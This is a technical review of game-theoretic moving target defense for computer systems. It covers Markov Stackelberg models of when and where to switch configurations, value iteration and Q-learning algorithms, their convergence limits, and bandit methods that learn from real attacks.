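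At a switching cost of 12,000, a defender whose interval is fixed at 21.3 hours does not toss a coin to choose the next configuration, because doing so would cost 488 an hour, more than keeping the current one. Tossing the coin every 55 hours would reduce this to 374 an hour. Above a switching cost of about 16,800, tossing the coin costs more than keeping the current configuration, whatever the interval. The best interval then drops from 70 hours back to 21.3, because the defender only has to restore the current configuration.

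In 2019, Li and Zheng were the first to optimize the interval and the next configuration jointly, for a single type of attacker. They required every transition to have a small minimum probability, so that the long-run cost would not depend on the starting configuration. They thought this would hurt the defender little, because a policy that abandons some configurations helps the attacker. But the minimum forces more switching as the number of configurations grows. With 30 configurations and a minimum of 0.01, a defender who wants to stay put still has to move 29 percent of the time. A year later, Li and colleagues removed the restriction, allowed several attacker types, and found in their experiments that the best policies did abandon some configurations.

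### The Markov Stackelberg game

The defender commits to a strategy made up of a transition matrix and an interval $\tau_i$ for each configuration $i$. The matrix entry $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from configuration $i$ to configuration $j$. When the system is in $i$ and the current interval ends, the defender draws the next configuration $j$ from row $i$ and keeps it for a time $\tau_i$.

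The length of stay in $j$ therefore depends on the configuration the system has just left. Li and colleagues made this choice because the transition probabilities already distinguish between destinations and because the problem stays within the standard theory of semi-Markov decision processes. The choice also avoids giving the attacker a clue about the current configuration. If strong configurations ran for 40 hours and weak ones for 10, an attacker who saw no switch after 10 hours would know that the system was in a strong one.

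At the start of each interval, the attacker knows the whole strategy, the previous configuration $i$ and hence the length $\tau_i$, but not the new configuration. An attacker of type $l$ chooses one attack $a$ from those the type can carry out. The attack takes a random time $\xi_{a,j}$ to break configuration $j$, or forever if it does not work there. A MySQL injection, for example, may work in both configurations that run MySQL. If $R^l_{a,j}$ is the attacker's gain per unit of time in control, the best attack $a_l$ maximizes

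$$\sum_j p_{ij}\, R^l_{a,j}\, E(\tau_i-\xi_{a,j})^+.$$

The defender expects type $l$ with probability $\pi_l$ and loses $L^l_{a,j}$ per unit of time while the system is compromised. The expected cost of the interval is

$$c_i = \sum_l \pi_l \sum_j p_{ij}\, L^l_{a_l,j}\, E(\tau_i-\xi_{a_l,j})^+ + \sum_j p_{ij}\,m_{ij}.$$

Staying in the same configuration has a positive cost $m_{ii}$, because the defender updates the system at the end of every interval to regain control. The defender minimizes total cost divided by total time over many intervals. The model reduces to the earlier cost-rate formula when there is one configuration and one attack, and to the 2017 web-application model when intervals have length 1, attacks are instant and the rows of the transition matrix are identical.

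### One threshold for every interval

As noted earlier, the game reduces to a semi-Markov decision process for the defender alone. Its state is the current configuration, and an action is a row of probabilities together with an interval. Let $z$ be the lowest possible average cost per unit of time, and let $h(i)$ measure how much more it costs in total to start from $i$ than from some reference configuration. The standard equation for such a problem is

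$$h(i) = \min_{p_i,\,\tau_i}\Big[c_i - z\,\tau_i + \sum_j p_{ij}\,h(j)\Big].$$

The term $z\tau_i$ is what an interval of that length would cost at the average rate. Lengthening the interval slightly adds expected loss at the rate at which the system is losing when the interval ends. At the best interval, that rate must equal $z$:

$$\sum_l \pi_l \sum_j p_{ij}\, L^l_{a_l,j}\, P(\xi_{a_l,j}\le\tau_i) = z.$$

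This condition is the earlier rule for a single configuration, with the average cost of the whole policy as the threshold. The threshold is the same whichever configuration the system came from, but the intervals differ because the loss rises faster after some moves than after others. The condition applies when the best interval lies strictly between the shortest and longest allowed and a small change in it would not make the attacker choose another attack.

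### Converting to equal time steps

The equation is hard to solve directly because the intervals vary and the defender has infinitely many actions. Li and colleagues use a conversion that Paul Schweitzer introduced in 1971 to replace the variable intervals with equal steps. Choose a step length $\eta$ shorter than the shortest allowed interval. In each step, the converted process has a cost of $c_i/\tau_i$ and moves from $i$ to another configuration $j$ with probability

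$$\tilde p_{ij} = \frac{\eta}{\tau_i}\,p_{ij}.$$

With the remaining probability it stays in $i$. An interval ends in any one step with probability $\eta/\tau_i$, so it lasts $\tau_i/\eta$ steps on average, or $\tau_i$ units of time. The converted interval has a random length, unlike the real one, which is fixed, but only the average length affects the long-run cost.

Suppose a defender alternates between configurations A and B. The interval chosen in A lasts 1 hour and costs 3, and the one chosen in B lasts 3 hours and costs 5. The true average cost is 8 every 4 hours, or 2 an hour. Averaging the two hourly rates, 3 and 1.67, would wrongly give 2.33. With half-hour steps, the converted process leaves A with probability 1/2 per step and B with probability 1/6. It spends a quarter of its steps in A and three quarters in B, so its average cost per hour is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1.67 = 2, which matches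 the true average.

### Searching for the best interval and probabilities

The algorithm keeps a value $V(i)$ for each configuration and improves these values in rounds. In each round, it tries every interval on a grid from the shortest to the longest allowed and finds the best row of probabilities for each. It then keeps the interval and row with the lowest total. Searching a grid avoids optimizing the interval and the probabilities at the same time. This usually loses little accuracy because the cost changes slowly near the best interval.

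For one interval $\tau$, let $w_{a,j}=E(\tau-\xi_{a,j})^+$ be the time attack $a$ would control configuration $j$. Let $\theta_j = m_{ij} + \eta\kappa V(j)$ be the cost of moving to $j$, including later costs, with $\kappa$ a factor explained below. The difficulty is that changing the probabilities can change which attack each type prefers. The program therefore includes a variable $n^l_a$ that equals 1 if type $l$ uses attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, with exactly one attack per type. It minimizes

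$$\sum_l \pi_l \sum_a n^l_a \sum_j p_{ij}\,w_{a,j}\,L^l_{a,j} + \sum_j p_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

subject to the condition, for every attack,

$$0 \;\le\; v_l - \sum_j p_{ij}\,w_{a,j}\,R^l_{a,j} \;\le\; (1-n^l_a)\,B,$$

where $B$ is a very large number. The left inequality makes $v_l$ at least as large as the attacker's gain from any attack. If $n^l_a = 1$, the right side is zero and $v_l$ equals the gain from attack $a$, so the program can select only an attack that is best for the attacker. If several are equally good, the minimization selects the one that costs the defender least, as a strong Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

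This is a mixed-integer quadratic program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and the objective multiplies them by probabilities. For the web service, the three attacker types have 34, 269 and 48 attacks, so each program has 351 binary variables and about 439,000 ways to choose one attack for each type. With four configurations and 26 intervals, every round requires solving 104 of these programs. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* states that solving times for mixed-integer programs can grow exponentially even when the objective is linear.

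The 2019 model is much faster to solve because it has one attacker type, each attack works against one configuration, and the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. These assumptions let the sorting rule described earlier replace the mixed-integer program, and the computation for one row grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of configurations.

### Value iteration and its guarantee

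Ordinary value iteration may never converge in this problem because the defender can choose any transition matrix, including one that keeps the system in one group of configurations or makes it cycle among them. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the old values by a factor $\kappa$ in each round. The factor is 1/2 for the first two rounds, then 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which works like discounting that gradually disappears. The algorithm stops when all configurations' values rise by nearly the same amount in a round, since another round would then hardly change their order.

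*Relative value iteration* subtracts the value of one reference configuration from all the others after each round. This keeps the numbers small without changing the comparisons between configurations. It has the same theoretical speed but usually needs fewer rounds. Li and colleagues made both versions much faster by requiring every configuration to have a small chance of moving to the reference configuration and setting $\kappa$ to 1. They conjecture that the policy stays close to optimal if that chance is small enough.

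Their convergence theorem guarantees that a best fixed policy exists and that the algorithm eventually finds one whose average cost is within any chosen margin of the minimum, but it gives no useful limit on how many rounds this takes. The theorem covers only the intervals on the grid, so getting arbitrarily close to the true minimum also requires a finer grid.

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the defender can choose any transition probabilities, which ensures that the system can get from any configuration to any other. The mobile app described earlier violates this assumption because it cannot move directly from Objective-C to Java. But it can get there in two moves, which seems to be enough for the proof.

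Li and colleagues also assume that the defender's cost per unit of time is bounded and changes continuously with the strategy. This assumption is harder to satisfy than they suggest. In the two-database game, the defender's payoff jumped from 0 to 1 when the probability of MySQL reached 4/7, because the attacker switched from staying away to injecting. Similar jumps can occur whenever the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses, as they do in the experiments below. Breaking ties in the defender's favor gives the lower cost at each jump, so each step of the algorithm still has a best choice, but the published proof does not cover costs that jump.

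### Experiments with a fixed interval

Li and Zheng tested their 2019 joint method on random systems with 5 to 30 configurations. They compared it with the uniform random policy and with a rule that uses each configuration less often the longer an attacker could hold it. Both alternatives used the best single interval for all configurations. The joint method had the lowest cost, and its advantage grew as configurations were added. Its advantage also grew when attacks took longer, because switching then made up more of the cost and neither alternative properly accounts for it. When all switches cost about the same, the second alternative did almost as well as the joint method.

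The 2020 experiments reuse the web service, with the altered switching costs and the staying cost of 2 described earlier. The weight $\alpha$ is needed because these costs and the vulnerability scores that stand for losses are in different units. The first experiment fixes the interval at 1, makes attacks instant and raises $\alpha$ from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. It compares the new method with the 2017 program and the uniform random policy.

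The new method had the lowest cost. The approximation error described earlier inflates its lead over the 2017 program, so its lead over the uniform policy is easier to interpret. Before weighting, the uniform policy has an average cost of 7.25 per interval, compared with 2 for staying in one configuration. Multiplying by the weight $\alpha = 2.5$ gives 18.1 and 5.

Li and colleagues also point to the route the system takes to its final configuration. At high weights, a system that starts in PHP with MySQL changes the language at a cost of 4 and then the database at a cost of 7, instead of moving directly at a cost of 12. The 2017 model cannot represent such a route. But the system takes this route only once, so it does not affect the long-run average cost that the method minimizes.

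### When the longest interval is always best

In the second experiment, the defender also chooses the interval, from 0.1 to 2.6 in steps of 0.1. Each attack takes an exponentially distributed time with mean $1/ES$, where $ES$ is the vulnerability's exploitability score, a number up to 10 that is higher when the vulnerability is easier to exploit. For a fair comparison, the 2017 program and the uniform policy each use their own best single interval for all configurations.

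All three methods did better than with the interval fixed at 1. The new one again had the lowest cost, but it improved the least. Li and colleagues explain that a defender who can choose how often to stay put already has some control over how often the system moves. This works because staying has a low cost in the experiment. The gain from optimizing the interval for each configuration, rather than choosing one good interval for all of them, is therefore smaller than the gain from optimizing the interval at all.

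When $\alpha$ was small, the best intervals were short and grew with the switching cost. Above $\alpha = 0.3$, all three methods set every configuration's interval to 2.6, the longest allowed. For most of the range tested, the researchers' limit therefore determined how often to switch.

The limit derived earlier on the cost of a worthwhile switch, the loss rate times the mean attack time, suggests why. Suppose the attacker's best attack has an exploitability score of 10, so that it takes 0.1 units of time on average, and causes a loss of 6 per unit of time. Restoring the system costs $2\alpha$ and prevents a loss of at most 0.6, so it stops being worthwhile at $\alpha = 0.3$. Above that, the defender's cost keeps falling as the interval grows, and the defender would never restore the system if the model allowed it.

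The longest interval is 26 times the mean attack time, so an attacker with a working exploit controls the system 96 percent of the time. At $\alpha = 1$, the defender spends 0.77 per unit of time on restoring the system to avoid losses of only 0.23. Raising the limit on the interval from 2.6 to 5.2 would halve both figures and lower the total cost. A defender who finds that a program always returns the longest interval should rerun it with a higher limit. If the interval keeps growing, the defender does better in the model by giving up periodic switching.

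### When the best policy stops moving

The new method's choice of configurations also changed with the cost. For $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.9, the system moved between the two PostgreSQL configurations, which have the lowest losses from attacks, and never returned to MySQL. From 0.9 upward, it settled on Python with PostgreSQL. The defender still restored the system every 2.6 units of time, but the attacker always knew what it was running.

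In the fixed-interval experiment, the system had settled in PHP with PostgreSQL instead. The best configuration to settle in therefore depends on how long attacks take as well as how much harm they do.

The weight $\alpha$ at which the system stops moving depends heavily on one switching cost that was changed from the system administrators' original estimate. In these experiments, changing the language under PostgreSQL costs 12, against 2 for staying, so each change adds 10. Under the original estimate, it would add only 2. Because $\alpha$ multiplies the switching cost, reducing the added cost to a fifth would raise the stopping point fivefold, to about 4.5, well beyond the range tested.

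### One attack per interval

Li and colleagues argue that the attacker does just as well by planning only for the current interval, because its actions can't affect later ones. The defender never changes its strategy in response to an attack, the attacker learns the configuration at the end of each interval whether or not the attack succeeds, and each update removes any access the attacker gained.

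The argument fails if the attacker's work carries over from one interval to the next. An attacker who has built an exploit for PostgreSQL can use it again whenever PostgreSQL returns, so it may be worth spending an interval on an exploit that is unlikely to work right away. In Datar and Dujardin's model, each failed probe improves the next one. After $k$ failures, the next probe succeeds with probability $1-e^{-b(k+1)}$, where $b$ sets how quickly the attacker learns. With $b = 0.1$, the chance is 10 percent on the first probe and 63 percent on the tenth. They assume that restoring the system erases all this progress. If some of it survived, the attacker would have a reason to plan ahead, and the defender's problem would need another state variable to record what the attacker already knows.

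A more serious weakness is that the attacker cannot change attacks during an interval. This matters little when intervals are short compared with attack times, but it makes a large difference at the longest interval in the experiment. Suppose two configurations are equally likely and each needs its own exploit, which takes 0.1 units of time on average. An attacker who must keep the first choice for the whole interval controls the system 48 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for one who tries the other exploit after 0.5 units without success. Randomizing the configuration hides it only until the attacker has had time to try the alternatives, so the model overstates the benefit of combining random switches with long intervals. The same caution applies to the 55-hour and 67-hour intervals in the table at the start.

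Real attackers may also choose less profitable attacks than the model expects, which does not always help the defender. Li and Zheng prove in *Robust Moving Target Defense against Unknown Attacks* that if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the equilibrium cost is an upper limit on the defender's cost, whatever the attacker does. The 2020 experiments score the attacker's gains and the defender's losses differently, so an attacker who misjudges which attack is most profitable could do more harm than the calculation predicts.

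### Knowing the attack times

Both sides in the model know the distribution of attack times for every attack and configuration, but the defender doesn't know how long a particular attack will take. The experiments derive the mean and spread of each distribution from exploitability scores, which rank vulnerabilities by how easy they are to exploit. These scores don't measure time, so taking $1/ES$ as the mean attack time sets an arbitrary scale. If every attack took ten times as long, the weight at which restoring the system stops being worthwhile would be ten times higher.

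Li and colleagues also drew 1,000 random attack times for each vulnerability and used their average as the attack time. Taken literally, this replaces a random time with a nearly fixed one. As the 40-hour example showed, that changes the best interval and the cost when switching costs are low, but it doesn't change the limit on worthwhile switching.

The defender also has to know each attacker type's gains and likelihood. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) calls complete knowledge of attackers' rewards unrealistic in most cases. Some later methods learn from attacks instead, including the one proposed in *A Factored MDP Approach To Moving Target Defense With Dynamic Threat Modeling* (Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar, 2024).

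### What the attacker learns between intervals

The assumption that the attacker always learns the previous configuration greatly affects the value of switching. In the example at the start, a defender with a switching cost of 12,000 has a total cost of 374 an hour. The defender has to toss a fair coin every time, because any tendency to stay would help an attacker who knows the previous configuration.

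Suppose instead that the attacker never learns any past configuration. The defender can then keep the same configuration in almost every interval. Over the long run, the system still spends half its time in each configuration, and the attacker still has to guess. Switching adds almost nothing to the average cost, and the total falls to about 281 an hour whether a switch costs 4,000 or 20,000.

| Cost of switching | Attacker always learns the previous configuration | Attacker never learns it |
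|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 281 | 281 |
| 12,000 | 374 | about 281 |
| 20,000 | 412 | about 281 |

At a switching cost of 20,000, this assumption alone raises the defender's cost by almost half and changes the best policy from switching rarely to never switching. The finding that the best policy settles in one configuration therefore depends partly on the assumption that the attacker always learns which configuration the system was in. Most attackers probably fall between the two columns, since a successful attack reveals the configuration and a failed one may reveal little. Feng and colleagues left the case of attackers with partial information to future work, and the later paper by Li and Zheng still assumes the worst case. A defender who can measure how quickly attackers identify a new configuration could judge which column is closer.

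## Planning against several attacker types with unknown payoffs

The methods so far assume that the defender knows how much each attack is worth to each type of attacker. Sengupta and Kambhampati drop this assumption and let the defender learn a policy by trial and error in a simulator. In their model, the Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, the defender chooses the next configuration at regular intervals set in advance, and may keep the current one.

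The model therefore learns where to move, and it affects how often the defender switches only through the option to stay. If ticks are $\delta$ hours apart and the defender stays with probability $q$ at each one, the configuration changes every $\delta/(1-q)$ hours on average. With an hourly clock and $q = 0.9$, that is every ten hours. But the model does not include attack times, so the defender cannot use it to choose between an hourly clock and a daily one.

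### The elements of the game

The formal definition has eight elements, including one discount factor for the defender and one for the attacker. Sengupta and Kambhampati apply it to the web service with four configurations and to a small cloud network.

| Element | Meaning | Web service | Cloud network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | One defender and one or more attacker types | Three attacker types | One attacker type |
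| States | What matters about the present | The current configuration | The attacker's location and level of access |
| Type probabilities | The chance of meeting each type in each state | The same in every state | Always 1 |
| Actions | What each player can do in each state | The defender picks a configuration; the attacker picks an exploit | The defender places an intrusion detector or none; the attacker picks an exploit |
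| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given both actions | The defender's choice becomes the next state | An undetected exploit takes the attacker further |
| Payoffs | What each player gains or loses in a step | Vulnerability scores, with switching costs for the defender | Vulnerability scores, with running costs for the defender |
| Discount factors | The weight on payoffs one step later | 0.8 for both sides | 0.8 for both sides |

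The cloud game comes from an earlier Markov game for detecting intruders in cloud networks. The attacker starts with ordinary user access to a directory server and wins by becoming administrator of a file server. The defender's reward for detecting an exploit reflects how much effort the exploit took. The defender also incurs a penalty for running a detector, because it uses network bandwidth or a machine's memory and processing power.

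The attacker's action affects the next state in the cloud game but not in the web game. This difference determines which of the convergence results below apply.

### One game for each state

Once the defender commits to a probability for each action in each state, every attacker type faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Each type has a best response that uses a single attack in each state, because mixing attacks gives a weighted average of their payoffs, which cannot be more than the best of them.

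Let $Q^D_l(s,d,a)$ be the defender's total discounted payoff if the defender chooses $d$ in state $s$, an attacker of type $l$ uses attack $a$, and both sides follow the equilibrium afterwards. It is the payoff from this step plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q^D_l(s,d,a) = U^D_l(s,d,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,d,a)\,V^D(s').$$

The attacker's total $Q^A_l$ has the same form. With these totals as payoffs, each state becomes a Bayesian Stackelberg game that lasts one step. If $\theta_l(s)$ is the probability of type $l$ in state $s$ and $x_d$ is the probability that the defender chooses $d$, the value of the state is

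$$V^D(s) = \max_x \sum_l \theta_l(s) \sum_d x_d\, Q^D_l(s,d,a_l),$$

where $a_l$ is the attack that maximizes $\sum_d x_d\,Q^A_l(s,d,a)$, with ties broken in the defender's favor. Sengupta and Kambhampati argue that a policy is an equilibrium of the whole game exactly when it solves the one-step game in every state. This turns out to be false in general, but their algorithm is built on it.

### One update of the learning algorithm

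The algorithm, Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning, replaces the unknown totals with estimates and corrects them one at a time. In each step it draws an attacker type, then picks an action for each side from the current policies or, occasionally, at random. The simulator returns both payoffs and the next state. With a learning rate $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm updates each side's estimate for that pair of actions:

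$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\beta)\times\text{old estimate} + \beta\,\big(\text{payoff} + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

It then solves the one-step game for the current state again.

As an invented example, suppose the service runs Python with MySQL. With probability 0.75, the attacker is a database attacker, who can attack either database. Otherwise, it is a general attacker, who can attack MySQL or Python. Suppose also that each attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so that one table is enough. The table below gives the current estimates of the defender's total loss.

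| Next configuration | MySQL attack | PostgreSQL attack | Python attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python with MySQL | 10 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Python with PostgreSQL | 4 | 8 | 6.5 |

A failed attack is still worth 4 in total because the estimates include later losses. If the defender picks MySQL with probability $x$, the database attacker expects $4 + 6x$ from the MySQL attack and $8 - 4x$ from the PostgreSQL attack. The defender's best choice is $x = 0.4$, where both attacks are worth 6.4. The general attacker prefers the Python attack, which is worth 6.5.

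Suppose the algorithm draws the database attacker, the defender moves to PostgreSQL, and the attacker uses the PostgreSQL attack. The defender loses 8 at once, and the current estimate of later losses from the new state is 5. With a discount factor of 0.8, the total is $8 + 0.8 \times 5 = 12$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for this pair of actions rises from 8 to 10.

The PostgreSQL attack is now worth $10 - 6x$, and the defender's best choice moves to $x = 0.5$, where the database attacker expects 7 from either attack. The general attacker took no part in this step but now also expects 7 from the MySQL attack, and so switches to it from the Python attack. Because a step involving one type can change what another type does, the algorithm solves the game for all the types after every step. Solving the game is NP-hard, but Sengupta and Kambhampati report that the solver needs less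 than a second even with more than 300 attacks.

### The web experiment

The first experiment uses the web-service data described earlier to compare the new algorithm with the uniform random policy, the 2017 mix, and two learning methods. EXP-Q learning estimates how well each defensive action has done but does not model the attacker's response. Nash Q-learning solves for a Nash equilibrium in each state instead of a Stackelberg equilibrium. Each defender faces an attacker who responds optimally to that defender's policy.

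| Method | Average time for one trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed policies | 84 seconds |
| Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning | 151 seconds |
| Bayesian EXP-Q learning | 225 seconds |
| Bayesian Nash Q-learning | More than 3,600 seconds |

Nash Q-learning was too slow to include in the comparison of rewards. Over six trials, the new algorithm beat the uniform policy in all four states. It also beat the 2017 mix and EXP-Q in the two states that the mix uses, and it tied with EXP-Q in the other two.

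The size of the gain is doubtful. Sengupta and Kambhampati report rewards close to 0, the highest possible, in the two states where their method did best. But in the 2017 game, even the best mix lost 3.25 per turn to attacks. The attacker in the web game cannot influence the next state and the defender can move anywhere, so the attack problem is the same every turn, even for a policy that depends on the state. With the same payoffs, such a policy would lose at least 3.25 per turn to attacks and could save at most the 1 point per turn that the 2017 mix loses to switching.

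The simulator may therefore use different payoffs or a different scale, or the simulated attackers may not yet have found their best attacks. In one trial, the defender's reward in another state dropped near episode 70, which the researchers attribute to two attacker types discovering powerful attacks. Until attackers make such discoveries, a defender that learns in a simulator can look safer than it is.

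### Why single-agent learners go in circles

A single-agent learner assumes each action has a stable average payoff, but a strategic attacker changes that payoff by responding to the learner's policy. EXP-Q's failure in one of the web states illustrates this problem.

In the updated example, suppose only the database attacker is present and the learner picks MySQL 90 percent of the time. The attacker uses the MySQL attack, so the learner loses 10 with MySQL and 4 with PostgreSQL, an average of 9.4. The learner therefore shifts toward PostgreSQL. Once PostgreSQL's probability passes one half, the attacker switches to the PostgreSQL attack and MySQL looks better. The uniform policy would lose only 7 on average, but the learner keeps moving past it, so the uniform policy can beat one learned over thousands of steps.

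EXP-Q also failed in the cloud experiment, where its rewards were consistently low in two of the three non-terminal states over ten trials of 100 episodes each. The Stackelberg learner beat both EXP-Q and the uniform policy in at least one state. Nash Q-learning was fast enough to run here because there was only one attacker type. It did slightly worse than the Stackelberg learner in one state and about as well in the others. Sengupta and Kambhampati attribute the difference to multiple Nash equilibria, which can mislead the learner.

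### Aborting a switch that slows the service

In a variant of the web game, the defender starts a switch but abandons it if the service drops too many requests or responds too slowly. The system then stays in its current configuration. A higher switching cost makes a switch more likely to fail, but no longer reduces the defender's reward.

Failed switches make the system more predictable. Suppose 40 percent of attempts to leave MySQL fail. A defender who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch stays on MySQL with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. To make both databases equally likely, the defender has to attempt the switch 83 percent of the time. If more than half of all attempts fail, the defender cannot make them equally likely even by attempting the switch every time.

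In six trials, the Stackelberg learner again did better than the uniform policy, and it beat EXP-Q in three of the four states. Unlike the 2017 model, the variant can represent failed switches, but it assigns no penalty to an aborted switch, even though users have already experienced the slowdown that triggered it. A defender who often attempts difficult switches would need to account for that slowdown in the reward.

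### Is the best policy stationary?

Sengupta and Kambhampati state that their algorithm converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. This is true only under two conditions, either of which can fail. The defender's best policy must be *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities depend only on the current state, and updating the states one by one must lead to that policy.

*Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) originally included a theorem that a stationary policy is always good enough. The corrected version marks the theorem as false and gives a counterexample from Vincent Conitzer, a game that passes through three states in a fixed order, whatever the players do. In the first state, the follower can take a small gain that makes the leader lose a large amount $M$. In the second, the leader can make the follower lose $M$ without losing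 anything itself.

The leader wants to punish the follower only for taking the gain. A stationary policy cannot do this, because the second state is the same whether or not the follower took the gain. The follower therefore takes it, and the leader loses $M$. A leader who remembers the follower's choice can threaten punishment, and the follower then declines the gain. Since $M$ has no upper limit, the best stationary policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

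This matters for a moving-target defense if the defender can observe attacks and respond in a way that hurts the attacker later. For example, the defender might threaten to run a hardened configuration for a week after any use of a certain exploit. The threat works only on an attacker who expects to return. In the web simulation, the algorithm draws a new attacker type at every step, so carrying out the threat would often punish a different attacker.

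Adding the last attack to the state would let the defender make such threats with a stationary policy. But the attacker's actions would then affect the next state, which makes the learning problem much harder.

### When updating state by state works

Value iteration applies the same updates as the learning algorithm, but with known payoffs. Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues prove in *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) that value iteration finds the best stationary policy in games where either the follower ignores the future or only the leader's actions affect the next state.

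The web game belongs to the second class, as does its variant with aborted switches. An attacker type's choice of attack doesn't affect the future of the game, so the attacker picks the attack with the highest immediate payoff. The theorem covers a single follower, but one can combine the attacker types into a single attacker whose action lists an attack for each type. The claim of convergence is therefore plausible for the web game, as long as "equilibrium" means the best stationary policy.

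The cloud game meets neither condition, because the attacker plans several steps ahead and each exploit can change the state. Bucarey and colleagues show what can go wrong in a game with just two states and two actions per player. The outcome depends on the leader's discount factor.

| Leader's discount factor | Is one stationary policy best from both states? | What value iteration does |
|---|---|---|
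| Below 1/5 | No | Settles on a policy |
| Between 1/5 and 1/3 | Yes | Settles on a different, worse policy |
| Above 1/3 | Yes | Cycles forever |

At a discount factor of 1/4, the best policy earns the leader 0.67 from the second state, while value iteration settles on a policy that earns 0. The cloud experiment's discount factor of 0.8 would fall in the range where this example cycles. Learning may still work in the cloud game, but a reward that levels off over 100 episodes does not prove that it has reached an equilibrium.

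Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, explain why value iteration can produce a poor policy. It compares the leader's options in a state while holding the follower's expectations about the future fixed, but a different leader policy would change those expectations and hence the follower's response. The leader therefore gets the best policy against a follower whose expectations do not match that policy.

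The published proof for the learning algorithm does not account for this dependence. It is meant to show that each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, but it computes the attacker's value in the next state as if the defender chose the probabilities that are best for the attacker rather than for itself. The proof also assumes that the attacker responds identically under both sets of estimates.

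The argument fails because a small difference in the estimated attacker payoffs can make a large difference to the defender's loss. Suppose two attacks are worth 5.00 and 4.99 to the attacker, whatever the defender does, and cause the defender losses of 1 and 9. Lowering the first value by 0.02 makes the attacker switch to the second attack, which raises the defender's loss by 8.

### Other ways to compute a policy

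Convergence is easier to guarantee in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves that value iteration converges to a unique value in such games. Most moving-target defenses are not zero-sum, because switching lowers the defender's payoff without raising the attacker's.

For general payoffs, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, give the first bound on the error after a finite number of rounds. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the error after $k$ rounds is at most

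$$\frac{6\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \frac{3\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term of the bound shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, but the second does not. The value $\varepsilon$ limits how much either player can lose if the other departs from the predicted action. At $\gamma = 0.8$, total payoffs lie between −5 and 5, so no error can exceed 10. The bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.67, but the only value of $\varepsilon$ that Jeong and Lee guarantee for every game is 10. In their model, the follower also sees the leader's actual action before responding, so the bound does not apply to a defense that relies on randomizing.

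A defender who knows the payoffs can search for the best stationary policy. Vorobeychik and Singh write this search as a mathematical program and speed it up by restricting the defender's action probabilities to a few values. On random games with six states, the approximate program took 25 seconds on average, while the exact one took 1,964 seconds. The approximate program also found better policies, because the solver for the exact one often stopped at a poor solution or found none.

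They used the approximate program to plan boat patrols around New York Harbor against attackers with different attitudes to risk and delay. Against more risk-averse attackers, the best patrol covered more targets. This effect shrank as both sides became more patient, because a patient attacker can wait until the boat is far from a valuable target. A defender against patient attackers may therefore gain less from the extra unpredictability of covering more targets.

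Kudo and Akimoto's method starts with any policy and accepts a change only if it leaves the leader at least as well off from every state. It computes the follower's true best response at each step, so the leader's results never get worse. But it may not reach the best policy, and it requires the leader to know the transition probabilities and the follower's best response.

To allow for threats, the defender has to plan over histories as well as states. In *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025), the planner tracks every situation that the follower's possible responses could have led to. One example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting a pot of money grow. Reasoning backwards state by state ends the game at once with payoffs of 1 and 0, although payoffs of 2 and 4 are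 available. The paper's method comes within any chosen margin of the leader's best result. But it also requires known payoffs, and the paper proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard even among policies without memory or randomness.

### Learning from real attacks

In the Stackelberg learning method, the payoffs are unknown only to the learning algorithm. Someone still has to build a simulator that returns a payoff for every attack, including the attacker's gain. Sengupta and Kambhampati consider learning from a real adversary nearly impossible because reinforcement learning needs too many interactions.

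Viswanathan and colleagues learn from real attacks with methods for *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. All of these methods assume that the defender knows the switching costs.

| Method | What else the defender needs beforehand | What the defender observes during use |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg Q-learning | Vulnerabilities, attacker types and both sides' payoffs | Nothing, once training ends |
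| FPL-MaxMin | Vulnerabilities, attacker types and their probabilities | Its own losses, each attacker's type and each attack |
| FPL-MTD | Nothing | Its own losses |

FPL-MTD keeps an estimate of the average reward from each configuration. In each round, it usually adjusts every estimate by a random amount, subtracts the cost of switching to that configuration, and picks the configuration with the highest result. With a small probability (0.7 percent in the experiments), it picks a configuration at random instead.

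The defender sees a reward only for the configuration in use, so configurations that it rarely picks would have too little influence on the averages. FPL-MTD corrects for this by dividing each reward by the probability of picking that configuration. Because this probability is hard to calculate, the program repeats the random choice until the same configuration comes up again and multiplies the reward by the number of repetitions, which on average equals one divided by the probability.

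FPL-MaxMin keeps a separate estimate for each vulnerability and attacker type, so an attack on one configuration also provides information about every other configuration with the same vulnerability. It rates a configuration by the worst attack each type could use against it, averages over the types, and subtracts the switching cost.

On the web-service data, no method performed best against every attacker type. The 2017 mix did poorly because it switched about 500 times in 1,000 rounds, as expected from a policy that picks between two configurations with equal probability each round.

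Viswanathan and colleagues also generated 20 larger systems, each with 10 to 20 configurations and 500 to 800 vulnerabilities. On these systems, both bandit methods performed about as well as the 2017 program, which was given all the payoffs. Against an attacker who responded to the defender's past choices, FPL-MTD's gain over the uniform policy was 72 percent larger than that of the best competitor with the same information.

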